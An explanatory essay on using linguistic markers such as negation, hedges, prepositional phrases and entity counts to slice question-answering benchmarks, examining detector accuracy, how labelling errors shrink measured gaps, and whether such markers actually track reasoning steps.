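Researchers suppose that negation adds a step, like the reversal in Clark and Chase's model. The clearest cases are separate words such as "not", "no" and "never". Affixal negation uses a prefix or suffix, as in "unlucky", "impossible" and "careless". Lexical negation is part of a word's meaning, as in "lack", "deny" and "avoid".

The usual way to detect negation is to search for words on a list. This works on a CommonsenseQA question about where a person would live "if they wanted no neighbors". It wrongly flags an invented question such as "Where can you buy bread no matter what day it is?", in which "no" doesn't exclude anything. A list of separate words also misses "What might an unlucky gambler lack?", which contains two negations, "un-" and "lack".

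Adding affixes to the list creates new errors. A search for words that begin with "un" finds "unlucky", but also "uncle" and "under". Hossain and colleagues used a detector trained on annotated text, which takes the surrounding words into account. It avoids most such mistakes, but it flags "homeless" in a question about conditions in a homeless shelter. The suffix means "without", but a reader understands "homeless shelter" as a kind of building without having to process a negation. Whether this is a false hit depends on how the researcher has defined negation.

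Affixes don't explain why the three counts differ so much. They make up 11.4 percent of the negations that Hossain and colleagues found in these questions, or about 21 of the 184. Without them, the count is still almost twice GreaseLM's 83. Contractions may be one cause, because a list that contains "not" as a whole word won't match "doesn't" or "can't" unless the program splits contractions first.

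The founding papers also disagree about "unlikely". *QA-GNN* lists it as a negation word, but *GreaseLM* calls it a hedge in discussing the question about the bug and the windshield. Both labels are reasonable, because "likely" expresses uncertainty and "un-" reverses it. In that question, though, the word acts much like "not". The QA-GNN model wrongly answered "motor vehicle", which is what a person would choose if the question had asked what was likely. A researcher could count such words under both markers and publish the scores with and without them.

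### Conjunction

The DRAGON paper treats conjunctions as a sign of multi-step reasoning, presumably because "and" can join two conditions that the answer has to meet. One of its question variations asks where someone would use a chair "and store one". A school meets both conditions but a trip meets only the first, so "and" correctly marks this question as one that needs multi-step reasoning.

Often "and" just joins two details about the same thing. The weasel question from CommonsenseQA mentions "a thin body and short legs", and the answer would still be a rabbit warren without "and short legs". A word list flags the question anyway, which is a false positive if the goal is to find questions with two conditions.

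A parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, can tell whether "and" joins two nouns or two clauses. Discarding the questions where it joins nouns would be a mistake, because some of them also require combining two facts. One question that Watson and colleagues print asks which borough contains both the neighbourhood of Chelsea and the office building 10 Hudson Yards. A person who didn't know the answer would have to look up both places and check that they match. A more reliable test is to try splitting the question in two and see whether the answer has to satisfy both halves. A person, and perhaps a language model, can do this, but a parser can't.

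Another of their examples is the question of whether Discovery Mine or Big Dan Mine produced more gold. Answering it takes two lookups and a comparison. A search for just "and" and "but", the only two conjunctions given as examples in the DRAGON paper, would miss it.

### Hedges

"Sometimes", one of the two example hedges in *GreaseLM*, strictly speaking expresses frequency rather than uncertainty, since a person can be certain that something happens sometimes. Hedges also have the vaguest link to reasoning of the five markers, because the founding papers don't name a reasoning step that a hedge adds. A hedge arguably changes the standard an answer has to meet, from what must be true to what is probably or occasionally true.

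Hedge detectors are also word lists. Yasunaga and colleagues use a question about a person who has to read a very dry book and "may become what". A list containing "may" would correctly flag this question, since the word expresses uncertainty. It would also wrongly flag "Where may visitors park overnight?", where "may" expresses permission, and "a wedding in May" if the program ignores capital letters. A list of single words would miss the hedge "tends to" in "What tends to happen to milk on a warm day?"

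A list of hedge words that works on everyday questions may fail on exams. The sample medical question in *GreaseLM* is about which option is "most likely associated with" the cause of a patient's symptoms. Exams routinely use this phrasing to mean that candidates should pick the best option. If "likely" is on the list, the hedge slice of a medical exam may contain a large share of the questions, regardless of their difficulty.

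The researcher also has to decide whether to search the answer options as well as the question. The correct answer to the question about the homeless shelter is "sometimes bad", so the hedge is in the option, not the question. QA-GNN and GreaseLM read both, so a slice based on the question alone misses some of the hedges and negations they have to process.

### Prepositional phrases

GreaseLM counts prepositional phrases because each may add a constraint on the answer. A prepositional phrase is normally a preposition followed by a noun phrase. "After prey" and "in a what" are both correct hits in the weasel question.

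*GreaseLM* also counts "to easier burrow" in that question, which makes three. But "burrow" is a verb here and "to" marks an infinitive, so under the usual definition this is a false hit and the question belongs in the slice with two phrases. The detector's part-of-speech tags may be the cause. The Penn Treebank, a standard tagging scheme, gives "to" the same tag in "to burrow" and "to the shop", so a program that relies on the tag alone can't distinguish them. The phrase arguably does constrain the answer, since it describes what the weasel is doing. But if infinitives count for that reason, the marker needs a different name and a wider definition.

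The same paper gives "What is a person considered a bully known for?" as an example of a question with no prepositional phrases, which appears to be a miss. The question contains the preposition "for", but its object, "what", has moved to the front. Rewriting the question as "A bully is known for what?" would move it to the slice with one phrase without changing the answer or the reasoning. CommonsenseQA contains questions in both styles, so some of the difference between the slices with no phrases and one phrase may come from the habits of the people who wrote the questions.

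### Entity mentions

Researchers use "entity" in two different senses. Watson and colleagues count named entities. They instruct the labelling model to include only dates and the proper names of things like people, organisations, places and products, so a general category such as "city" doesn't count. In QA-GNN, the entities are ConceptNet nodes, which exist for "hair" and most other everyday words.

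A count of ConceptNet entities is close to a count of content words. For example, KagNet, whose linking procedure QA-GNN follows, links "adult", "use" and "glue stick" in the question "Where do adults use glue sticks?", leaving only "where" and "do". Questions with more than ten entities are therefore mostly long questions. A question can be long because it includes a story before a request for a simple fact, so a high entity count doesn't necessarily mean that the question requires more reasoning.

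The usual linker compares strings. Xikun's *greaselm-csqa*, a release of the trained GreaseLM model for CommonsenseQA, includes an 11-megabyte list of concepts and a 42.6-megabyte file of matching patterns, which suggests a lookup of this kind. *COCO-EX* (Becker, Korfhage and Frank, 2021) tested how well simple string matching works. In a version of CommonsenseQA with 12,247 questions, it linked 99,217 concepts in the questions and 106,681 in the answer options, or 8.1 per question and 1.7 per option. The QA-GNN paper splits questions at ten entities without stating whether the count includes an answer option. Because the average is so close to ten, including an option would probably move many questions across that threshold.

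Becker and colleagues then asked two annotators to check the links for 25 of these questions. Of the 220 linked concepts, 152 (69 percent) were informative. ConceptNet contains nodes such as "there" and "the", which a string-matching program can wrongly count as entities. The matching also missed at least one meaningful concept in eight of the 25 questions. It can also pick the wrong node. For example, "brains" matches the node "brains", which has 131 connections, but not "brain", which has 1,799.

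Their own tool, COCO-EX, takes more steps before it accepts a match. It extracts phrases with a parser, reduces words to their dictionary forms, looks up every node that contains them and discards nodes that differ too much from the original phrase. In the same 25 questions, 190 of its 192 concepts were informative, and it found every meaningful concept in 20 of the questions. On 25 OpenBookQA questions the improvement was less clear. The share of informative concepts rose from 62 to 72 percent, but the number of questions in which every meaningful concept was found fell from 16 to 14.

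Both linkers count graph nodes, and one phrase in the text can match several. For example, "walk the dog" matches both "walk the dog" and "walking a dog". Two papers that split questions at the same entity count may therefore have quite different slices unless they also use the same linker.

### How accurate the detectors are

Two measures describe a detector's errors. Precision is the share of flagged items that really have the marker, and recall is the share of items with the marker that the detector finds. The F1 score combines them into one number:

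F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Hossain and colleagues trained a small version of RoBERTa to mark each word as inside or outside a negation cue. The detector reached a precision of 93.3 percent and a recall of 94.3 percent, for an F1 of 93.8. Both the training and test material came from Sherlock Holmes stories, so these figures do not measure how often it errs on CommonsenseQA, where the sentences are shorter and sometimes ungrammatical.

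Word lists do much worse when people can express the same thing in many ways. In *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) searched 196 hotel-review test sentences for those about location. The keyword "location" found only 5.9 percent of the location sentences, or about two. After reading 30 percent of the location sentences, they wrote a better pattern with terms such as "walk", "close to" and "neighborhood", which raised recall to 65 percent. Negation has fewer common forms than location does, so a list should miss less of it, but any list written without reading a sample of the questions could still miss many cases.

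SemSlicer instead uses a language model as the detector. The user supplies a criterion, which the tool turns into a question such as "Is the text related to location?" A stronger model, here GPT-4 Turbo, can revise the question and label eight example texts for the prompt. A cheaper model then answers yes or no for every text in the dataset. Yang and colleagues, who built the tool, tested nine configurations on 26 slices that already had correct labels.

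| Slice | F1, simplest prompt | F1, with examples and a human-edited prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Location (hotel reviews) | 49.1 | 87.9 |
| Price (hotel reviews) | 95.9 | 95.8 |
| Service (hotel reviews) | 37.3 | 55.0 |
| Comments that mention men | 12.3 | 10.9 |
| Average of all 26 slices | 63.0 | 75.9 |

The results vary very widely around the average, and human editing didn't improve all of them. A labeller that handles one marker well may not handle another. These slices are also about topics and groups of people, so they don't measure how well a language model detects grammar. The labelling model, Flan-T5-XXL, is old and small by current standards, and a newer one would probably do better.

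The human labels used as ground truth also contained errors. Yang and colleagues read 40 comments that SemSlicer had flagged but the annotators had not, taken from four slices with low precision. They judged that 24 of them did belong in the slice. They were judging their own tool, but their examples are plausible, such as a comment that mentions "scripture" without using the word "Christian".

The method is cheap, which matters for large benchmarks. Watson and colleagues estimated that labelling 6,000 texts for one slice would cost $0.26 to $9.56, against $432 for paid annotators. The method also lets researchers define a marker in ordinary words. Their negation prompt, for example, lists "without", "hardly" and "scarcely" alongside "not", and requires the negation to change the truth of the main statement. The labels still need checking. In one of their published examples, the labeller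 counted "first" as a superlative in a question about the first stage of cellular respiration.

Parsers are harder to compare because developers usually report their accuracy over all grammatical relations rather than for each marker. A parser and a language model can also give sharply different results even when both seem to measure the same thing. In the study by Watson and colleagues, GPT-4o labelled complex clause structure and a parser counted the clauses, and the two measures gave opposite results. A paper that used only one of these measures could have reported its result as the effect of clauses.

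### What labelling errors do to the result

Even a poor detector can reveal a gap in accuracy, but the gap will usually look smaller than it is. Suppose a model has accuracy A on questions that really contain negation and accuracy B on the rest. Let PPV (positive predictive value) be the share of flagged questions that the detector labels correctly, which is the same as precision. Let NPV (negative predictive value) be the same share for unflagged questions. If the detector's errors are unrelated to whether the model answers correctly, each group is a simple mixture:

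accuracy on flagged questions = PPV × A + (1 − PPV) × B

accuracy on unflagged questions = (1 − NPV) × A + NPV × B

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

observed gap = (PPV + NPV − 1) × true gap

where the true gap is B − A. With perfect labels the factor is 1. With labels assigned at random it is 0, and the gap disappears.

For example, suppose 180 of 1,200 questions contain negation, and a model answers 58 percent of those correctly and 78 percent of the others. A short word list flags 90 questions, 81 of which contain negation. A broad pattern flags 324 questions, and half of them contain negation.

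| | Short word list | Broad pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Negated questions found, out of 180 | 81 | 162 |
| False hits | 9 | 162 |
| PPV | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| NPV | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Observed gap (true gap: 20 points) | 16.2 | 9.6 |

The short list gives the better estimate even though it misses more than half of the negated questions. The missed questions are counted among more than a thousand others, where they barely change the average, while false hits make up half of the broad pattern's slice. Precision therefore matters more than recall for a rare marker. However, low recall makes the slice smaller and its score noisier. The slice also represents only the kinds of negation on the list, so a result based on "not" and "never" may not hold for "unlucky" and "lack".

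If the detector from Hossain and colleagues had the same error rates on CommonsenseQA, the measured gap for their 184 questions would be about 0.92 times the true gap. A true gap of 10 points would shrink only slightly, to 9.2.

False hits also affect the gains that the founding papers report. The gain measured on a slice is the average of the gain on questions with the marker and the gain on false hits, weighted by their shares of the slice. If a new system gains 10 points on negated questions and 4 on others, it will gain 7 on a negation slice that is half false hits.

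Watson and colleagues reason similarly when they expect noisy labels to weaken the associations they measure but not reverse them. For a single marker, this holds as long as PPV and NPV add up to more than 1 and the errors are unrelated to the model's answers. The second condition can fail. One of the datasets that Yang and colleagues used contains comments for testing hate-speech detectors. The detector they tested was correct on 70.6 percent of the comments about gay people, slightly above its overall accuracy of 69.4 percent. On the comments that SemSlicer selected for the same slice, labelling errors lowered the measured accuracy to 63.8 percent, significantly below average.

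A likely explanation is that SemSlicer also selected comments about trans people, on which the hate-speech detector was correct only 53.3 percent of the time. Combining the two groups in full would give 62.7 percent, close to the observed figure. Something similar could happen with negation if one language model labels the questions and another is tested on them, because both may miss the same awkward negations. The unflagged group would then include those questions and the tested model's errors on them, so the observed gap would shrink by more than the formula predicts.

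### Checking a slice by hand

Researchers can find most of these problems in an afternoon by reading a few hundred questions. They should do this before looking at the models' scores by slice, so that the results don't influence how they define the markers.

1. Write the definition down, with a decision on each awkward case: affixes, words like "lack", "unlikely", infinitives with "to", and markers that occur only in the answer options.
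2. Run the detector and draw separate random samples from the flagged and unflagged questions, perhaps 100 of each. If it has flagged fewer than 100, as in GreaseLM's negation slice, read them all.
3. Have two people label the sample independently, without seeing the detector's labels or any model's answers. Report how well they agree, then settle the differences.
4. Calculate PPV from the flagged sample and NPV from the unflagged one, and use them to estimate how far the gap has shrunk.
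5. Compare the model's accuracy on the false hits with its accuracy on correctly unflagged questions, and its accuracy on the misses with that on the correct hits. Large differences mean that the formula doesn't apply.

Simple percentage agreement is misleading for a rare marker. Two people who each label a random tenth of the questions as negated will agree on 82 percent of them by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

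kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the two agree on 95 percent of the questions, kappa is (0.95 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or about 0.72. Becker and colleagues reported 0.78 for their annotators. A low value usually means that the definition is unclear, which a better detector won't fix.

The fifth step can detect only large differences, because a sample of 200 may contain too few errors to reveal smaller ones. This matters little when a detector makes few errors.

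Finally, the researcher should publish the word list, pattern or prompt, the version of any parser or model that applied it, and the IDs of the questions in each slice. The IDs are the most useful part, because others can use them to score a new model on exactly the same questions. They would also make it easy to find out why three groups counted 83, 114 and 184 negated questions in the same development set.

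## Checking whether a marker tracks reasoning steps

Even a perfect detector shows only that a question contains certain words, and the founding papers never measured whether questions with those words take more reasoning. An easy first check is to compare a plain language model's scores on questions with and without the marker. If the marker goes with extra reasoning steps, the model should do worse where it appears, but RoBERTa often did better.

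In the DRAGON paper, Yasunaga and colleagues reported that RoBERTa correctly answered 67.6 percent of questions with no prepositional phrases, 73.1 percent of those with three, and 74.5 percent of those with more than ten entities. In *GreaseLM* too, RoBERTa did worst on the questions with no prepositional phrases. Similarly, in *JointLK*, QA-GNN got 76.6 percent right on questions with up to seven entities and 77.5 percent on those with more. Negation is the only marker that clearly went with lower scores. RoBERTa got 61.7 percent of the negated questions right in the DRAGON paper. In *JointLK*, which used a word list to identify 133 negated questions, QA-GNN got 72.2 percent of them right, compared with 77.0 percent overall.

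The prepositional phrases miss the prediction by a wide margin. If each phrase added a step that RoBERTa got right 95 percent of the time, three phrases should have cut its score to about 58 percent:

67.6 × 0.95³ ≈ 58

Its actual score was 15 points higher.

One likely reason is that extra phrases carry clues. Without "to easier burrow after prey", the weasel question would be only where a weasel has a thin body and short legs, which nobody could answer. A constraint can also make the right option easier to pick by ruling out wrong ones.

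Antoine, Béchet and colleagues found some direct evidence for this in *A linguistically-motivated evaluation methodology for unraveling model's abilities in reading comprehension tasks* (2025). They used 1,785 French questions to test seven features that might make questions about a document harder. For each question, annotators had marked the situation it concerned, such as an attack or a loss, and the participants and circumstances that the text supplied. Six models scored 1 to 4 points lower (out of 100) when the text supplied at most two of these elements than when it supplied more. On a set of English questions, 48 models scored 3.8 points lower on average, but ChatGPT made the labels for that set, and human checkers judged only 66 percent of its lists of elements fully correct. The differences are small, and these elements aren't the same as entity mentions, but the results go against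 the DRAGON paper's assumption that more entities make a question harder.

### The same pattern in large language models

Models also sometimes score higher on medical exam questions with negation, where we would expect them to score lower. *Harnessing advanced large language models in otolaryngology board examinations* reports that GPT-4 got 58.4 percent of negated questions right and 51.5 percent of the others. The researchers suggested that the GPT-4 models might be better equipped to interpret negation. But a model that interpreted every negation perfectly would only do as well on negated questions as on comparable questions without negation, so it would need some other advantage to do better.

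The question format may be a marker that tracks reasoning steps. Of the 2,576 questions, 2,097 have a single correct option. The other 479 can have several, and a model must pick all of them to score. Most models did far worse on these 479.

| Model | One correct option | Several possible | Negated | Not negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.0 | 31.9 | 60.0 | 54.5 |
| GPT-4 | 58.5 | 28.0 | 58.4 | 51.5 |
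| GPT-4o mini | 58.1 | 28.2 | 56.4 | 51.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30.6 | 28.4 | 20.5 | 32.6 |

The comparison of negated with other questions pools the two formats. If nearly all the negated questions have one correct option, as "Which of these is not a symptom?" does, GPT-4's 58.4 percent would match its usual score on that format and would not show any particular skill with negation. Claude 3 Haiku, for which the format made almost no difference, is also the model that did much worse on negated questions. This explanation is a guess, but counting the negated questions in each format would show whether it is right.

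Accuracy in this exam tended to be lower on longer questions, as one would expect if they take more work. But the correlations were weak, between −0.04 and −0.15, so length accounts for at most about 2 percent of the variation in accuracy.

Conjunction does no better as a sign of difficulty. Simsek, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models on European Gastroenterology Board-Style Questions*, put 203 questions to five models, five times each. The 19 "conjunction" questions were the easiest type, with an average of 84.6 percent correct, and clinical cases were the hardest at 71.2 percent. Each conjunction question accounts for about five points of that type's score, however. Simsek and colleagues also don't define the type, so it may not mean questions that contain "and". But it evidently isn't their label for questions that take two steps, because they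 assigned each question to exactly one type and put 31 questions in a separate "two-step questions" type.

The clearest case of models doing better on more complex text comes from stories that test theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. Kozachenko, Guiomar and Stanczak (2025), in *On the Role of Linguistic Features in LLM Performance*, measured the linguistic complexity of 2,860 such stories and tested six models on them. The models got 74 to 95 percent right on the more complex stories and 51 to 77 percent on the simpler ones. Kozachenko and colleagues note that people show the opposite pattern and suggest that the models may rely on surface cues.

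Another part of the explanation seems to be that the complex stories stated what the characters thought or knew, while the simple ones left it for the reader to infer. A sentence such as "Anna doesn't know that Ben moved the keys" contains a negation and an embedded clause, but it also saves the reader a reasoning step by stating what a shorter story would leave them to work out. A researcher who used linguistic complexity as a proxy for reasoning here would therefore rank the two groups of stories in the wrong order.

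Verbs of knowing raised accuracy by 4 to 10 percent, and markers of contrast lowered it by 5 to 9 percent. If the contrast markers include "but", one of the DRAGON paper's two example conjunctions is associated with lower accuracy in these stories.

### Labelling the steps

Scores alone can't settle whether a marker tracks reasoning, because a slice can be easy or hard for many reasons. A proper check needs a sample of questions for which someone has recorded the steps. The most explicit way is to break each question into a chain of simpler ones, each of which takes a single fact or operation, and count the links. Some plausible chains look like this:

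| Question | Markers | Chain | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher doesn't tolerate noise during a test in their what? | Negation, two prepositional phrases | Where does a teacher give a test? | 1 |
| Where would a person live if they wanted no neighbors? | Negation | Which of these places have no neighbours? In which of those can a person live? | 2 |
| Who is the mayor of the city where Mozart was born? | One prepositional phrase | Where was Mozart born? Who is the mayor there? | 2 |
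| Did Discovery Mine or Big Dan Mine produce more gold? | Two named entities | How much did the first produce? How much did the second produce? Which is more? | 3 |

The first two questions come from CommonsenseQA. Both contain a negation, but the reader needs it to answer only the second. The Mozart question has no negation, "and" or hedge, but answering it takes two lookups.

Step counts depend on what the answerer already knows. Someone who has read an article about Salzburg's mayor that mentions Mozart may recall the mayor's name at once. Annotators need an agreed source of facts, such as a set of documents, a patient's record or a knowledge graph, and should count steps from those facts. Most everyday questions have no such source. Experts can instead rate how much reasoning each of these questions takes, but their ratings will agree less.

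With the labels in hand, the researcher compares two shares: how many of the questions with the marker take several steps, and how many of those without it do. If the marker affects accuracy only through the number of steps, then

expected gap = (multi-step share with marker − multi-step share without) × accuracy gap between one-step and multi-step questions

In *Reasoning or Knowledge*, Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to separate medical questions that require multi-step reasoning from those answerable by recalling a fact, and had experts validate the approach. Across 11 widely used medical benchmarks, 32.8 percent of the questions required multi-step reasoning. The models they tested consistently did worse on those questions. HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model trained to reason, got 44.8 percent of them right, compared with 56.9 percent of the recall questions.

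Now suppose that 14 percent of these questions contain a negation, that half of the negated questions take several steps, and that 30 percent of the others do. (Together these make up the 32.8 percent.) That would be a fairly informative marker, but the expected gap is tiny:

(0.50 − 0.30) × 12.1 ≈ 2.4 points

Differences in topic, format or answer options can easily hide a difference of that size. In the ear, nose and throat exam, GPT-4's scores on the two question formats differ by 30 points. If a paper reports a gap of 10 points or more for a marker, extra reasoning steps therefore probably don't explain all of it, unless the marker predicts those steps very well or the model is much worse at them than HuatuoGPT-o1.

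For markers that are counts, such as the number of prepositional phrases, the researcher can average the number of reasoning steps at each count. If questions with three phrases take no more steps on average than questions with none, the marker fails to track reasoning steps, regardless of the accuracy figures.

Labelling by hand is slow, and language models can do part of it. In *Can LLMs Estimate Cognitive Complexity of Reading Comprehension Items?*, Hwang, Kim and Lee (2026) had models estimate the scope of the evidence a reader needs and how far the reader must transform it to reach the answer, both of which normally require human annotators. The estimates were reasonably close, but the models sometimes misidentified these features in their own reasoning even when their answers were correct, so a researcher still needs some human labels for comparison. A trained classifier also needs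 to be checked against human labels. The one Thapa and colleagues built works from text and could learn, for example, that a long patient history usually goes with reasoning, which would make the classifier partly a marker itself.

### Negations that can be ignored

For negation, a simpler check than counting steps is to remove the negation and see whether the correct answer changes. If it doesn't, a model can ignore the negation without losing accuracy. Hossain and colleagues did this check by hand for seven benchmarks that test different aspects of language understanding.

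| Benchmark | Task | Negated items examined | Negation can be ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Answer everyday questions | 184 | 45.1% |
| SST-2 | Judge whether a film review is positive | 263 | 63.0% |
| STS-B | Rate how similar two sentences are | 225 | 95.6% |
| QQP | Decide whether two questions mean the same | 1,000 | 97.4% |
| QNLI | Decide whether a text answers a question | 852 | 97.7% |
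| WiC | Decide whether a word has the same sense twice | 99 | 100% |
| WSC | Work out whether a pronoun refers to a given noun | 52 | 100% |

Negation works best as a marker in CommonsenseQA, but even there 83 of the 184 negations don't affect the answer. One question asks what a traveller should do "in case of unexpected costs", and the answer is to have money, which would also be right for expected costs. Separate words such as "not" changed the answer about as often as prefixes and suffixes did (55.2 against 52.4 percent), so leaving affixes out of the word list wouldn't help.

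Hossain and colleagues then scored RoBERTa separately on the two kinds using macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each possible answer.

| CommonsenseQA questions | RoBERTa, macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Without negation | 0.60 |
| With negation | 0.53 |
| Negation can be ignored | 0.62 |
| Negation changes the answer | 0.47 |

RoBERTa did as well on questions where the negation made no difference as on questions without one, so its whole deficit came from questions where the negation mattered. An ordinary negation slice averages both kinds of negated question, which roughly halves the effect, from 0.13 to 0.07. A new system could also raise its score on such a slice by improving only on questions where the negation is irrelevant, and readers couldn't tell from the founding papers' tables whether this had happened.

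Even so, a model that ignored every negation should score below chance on these questions, and RoBERTa did far better than that.

The same goes for QA-GNN. A model that ignored every negation could match its 82 correct answers on the 114 negated questions from Hao and colleagues only if the negation changed the answer in about 10 of them. If the share is close to the 55 percent that Hossain and colleagues found, the number is about 63. With 77.8 percent right on the remaining 51 questions and 10 percent right on these, a model that ignored them all would get

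51 × 0.778 + 63 × 0.10 ≈ 46 correct

That is 36 short of QA-GNN's actual score. The two groups defined negation differently, so the 55 percent may not apply exactly, but it would have to be badly wrong to explain such a large gap. QA-GNN must respond to many of the negations or find the right options through some other cue.

Removing the negation from a question shows whether a model can ignore it and still answer correctly, but not how much work the negation adds for a model that reads it. Some negations change the answer but require almost no extra reasoning. Still, anyone using accuracy on negated questions to test reasoning should start with the 101 CommonsenseQA questions in which the negation changes the answer.

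### Questions written to need several hops

Some benchmarks are designed to measure reasoning steps more directly, with questions written to require a set number of hops. In HotpotQA, the best known, each of the 113,000 questions draws on two Wikipedia paragraphs. But a model can sometimes answer a two-step question without taking both steps. If the documents supplied with the Mozart question mention only one mayor, a model can pick that name without finding out where Mozart was born.

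Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested how often this happens by building a model that reads each paragraph separately and so can't combine facts from two of them. It reached an F1 score of 67 on HotpotQA, comparable to the best multi-hop systems of the time. People who saw only some of the necessary paragraphs could still answer more than 80 percent of the questions. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, estimated how much of a model's score depends on connecting the facts. XLNet, a large language model of the period, scored 72 F1 points on HotpotQA, and they attributed only 18 of those to reasoning across several facts.

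The number of hops a question was designed to require is therefore an upper limit on the number it needs. To find out how many it needs, annotators should try to answer it with part of the evidence missing, as people did in the first of these studies.

Few benchmarks record both hops and entities, which would allow a direct test of the entity marker. One that does is M3-VQA, a set of 13,125 questions about images. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *M3-VQA*, counted the people, brands, animals and other entities in each question and its image, and separately counted the pieces of evidence in the chain that leads to the answer. These are the percentages correct for three of the models they tested:

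| Number of hops or entities | Qwen2.5-VL-72B, by hops | Qwen2.5-VL-72B, by entities | InternVL2.5-78B, by hops | InternVL2.5-78B, by entities | MiniCPM-V-2.6, by hops | MiniCPM-V-2.6, by entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9 | 30.8 | 43.5 | 29.8 | 31.5 | 19.2 |
| 2 | 29.5 | 35.5 | 27.2 | 32.5 | 19.1 | 23.1 |
| 3 | 34.2 | 36.2 | 33.4 | 34.4 | 23.1 | 25.3 |
| 4 or more | 29.2 | 29.2 | 29.1 | 29.1 | 25.1 | 25.1 |

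Accuracy drops sharply between one hop and two, as expected if extra hops make questions harder. A researcher with only the entity counts would instead see accuracy rise from one entity to three.

The group sizes explain why. The benchmark has 2,992 questions with one entity but only 1,092 with one hop, so at least 1,900 of the single-entity questions, or 64 percent, take two or more hops. For example, one question shows a stadium and asks which country the sport played there comes from, which involves one entity but a chain of lookups. The group with four or more hops and the group with four or more entities have the same size (4,306) and the same scores for every model, so they appear to contain the same questions. The entity count is therefore a poor proxy for the number of hops mainly when it is low.

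After the second hop, accuracy stays roughly flat or rises, even though the hop labels come from the evidence. Ma and colleagues built many of the longer questions by asking about several entities in parallel, for instance which country of origin is most common among some breeds of cat. A model can guess the most common country without knowing where every breed comes from. Four parallel lookups may well be easier than two in sequence, where a single mistake makes the answer wrong.

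### Hop counts in health records

The best recent evidence that reasoning steps predict accuracy comes from hospital records. In *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure*, Basu (2026) sorted clinicians' questions about real patients' records into four levels before running any model on them.

| Hops | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retrieve one fact | What is the patient's current allergy list? |
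| 2 | Combine two facts, or compare one with a threshold | Did the patient have an elevated white cell count on admission? |
| 3 | Three steps, such as a lookup, a guideline and a judgement | Is this patient eligible for supplemental breast cancer screening? |
| 4 | Combine four or more entries or periods | Summarize all specialist consultations and flag unresolved recommendations. |

The three-hop example has no negation, conjunction or hedge, so a word list would treat it as an easy question. The models did find such questions harder:

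| Model | 1 hop (111 questions) | 2 hops (46) | 3 hops (42) | 4 hops (102) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.6 | 28.3 | 21.4 | 17.6 |
| GPT-4o | 37.8 | 26.1 | 23.8 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.8 | 28.3 | 28.6 | 23.5 |

Each extra hop lowered Claude's odds of a correct answer by 28 percent. The decline was steeper for GPT-4o and shallower for GPT-5.4.

This check depends heavily on the hop counts, which came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models under test. When the same model relabelled 50 questions, the kappa between its two sets of labels was 0.79, but GPT-4o agreed with it only moderately (0.46). Three physicians who labelled the same 50 questions agreed with each other about as poorly (0.49 on average), mostly because they differed on whether a question took two steps or three. Basu reports that their majority vote matched Claude's label on 47 of the 50 questions, but also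 that only 37 had an unambiguous majority, and these two figures are hard to reconcile. The labels probably distinguish one hop from four reliably, but they are less certain for the levels in between.

The type of answer requested also varies with the number of hops. At one hop, 97 percent of the questions ask for a fact, while at four hops more than three-quarters ask for a summary or some other composed text. A long summary can fall short of the reference answer in more ways, regardless of the reasoning required. Basu addressed this by adjusting for question type, which made the effect of hops stronger, and by looking at comparison questions alone. On those, Claude's accuracy fell from 50.0 percent at two hops to 26.7 percent at three and 20.0 percent at four. This result is useful support, although it is based on 66 questions.

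A harder problem is that Basu cut each record to 8,000 characters before giving it to the models, which shortened about 95 percent of the records. This alone could make accuracy fall with the number of hops. If each entry a question needs has an 80 percent chance of remaining after the cut, a one-hop question is answerable 80 percent of the time and a question that needs four entries only 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴), even for a model that combines entries perfectly.

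Basu checked whether the shortened records still contained the answers by looking for words from each reference answer. At least one word appeared for 79 percent of one-hop questions and 93 to 95 percent of the rest, though longer answers have more chances of a match. When a match required 30 percent of the words, the shares were between 39 and 52 percent, with the lowest at four hops. Allowing 32,000 characters was a better check, and accuracy still fell from 30.6 percent at one hop to 14.7 percent at four, which is evidence against shortening as the main cause of the decline.

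Hop count predicts failure in this study, but the types of error don't establish that faulty reasoning causes most of the failures. At four hops, 72.5 percent of Claude's responses were omissions, in which it declined to answer or gave nothing relevant. Only about 4 percent had the right facts and the wrong conclusion. Basu takes the omissions to mean that the model doesn't attempt the synthesis, but they could equally mean that it detected that something was missing from the record.

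### Whether thinking helps more on complex questions

Another way to validate a marker is to test whether writing out the reasoning before answering helps a model most on marked questions, as it should if those questions take more steps. This test fails even in the health-record study, where the step labels are fairly good. Letting Claude think first changed its accuracy by +3.6 points at one hop, +2.1 at two, −2.4 at three and +2.0 at four. Claude did write more on questions with more hops, averaging 70 tokens (word fragments) at one hop and 136 at four. But at any given hop level, it also wrote more before wrong answers than before right ones, so the amount of text reflects difficulty in general and not just the number of steps.

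*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found the same for factual questions. The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 short questions whose makers labelled which ones require reasoning or several steps. Each model answered each question up to 100 times, with reasoning switched on and then off, and the researchers measured how much reasoning raised the chance of at least one correct answer. They found no evidence that complex questions, meaning those with either label, benefited more than simple ones. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, they couldn't rule out that reasoning gave no benefit at all on the complex questions. Only about a tenth of the set is complex, so the estimates are imprecise and the study could have missed a moderate difference.

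Their further experiments explain why thinking might help with a one-step question. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on single attempts still rose from 20.6 percent without reasoning to 26.2 percent, so the extra computation helped even though the text had no content. They also found that models use the reasoning to list related facts, which makes the right one easier to recall. A large benefit from thinking may therefore indicate an obscure fact rather than a question with many steps.

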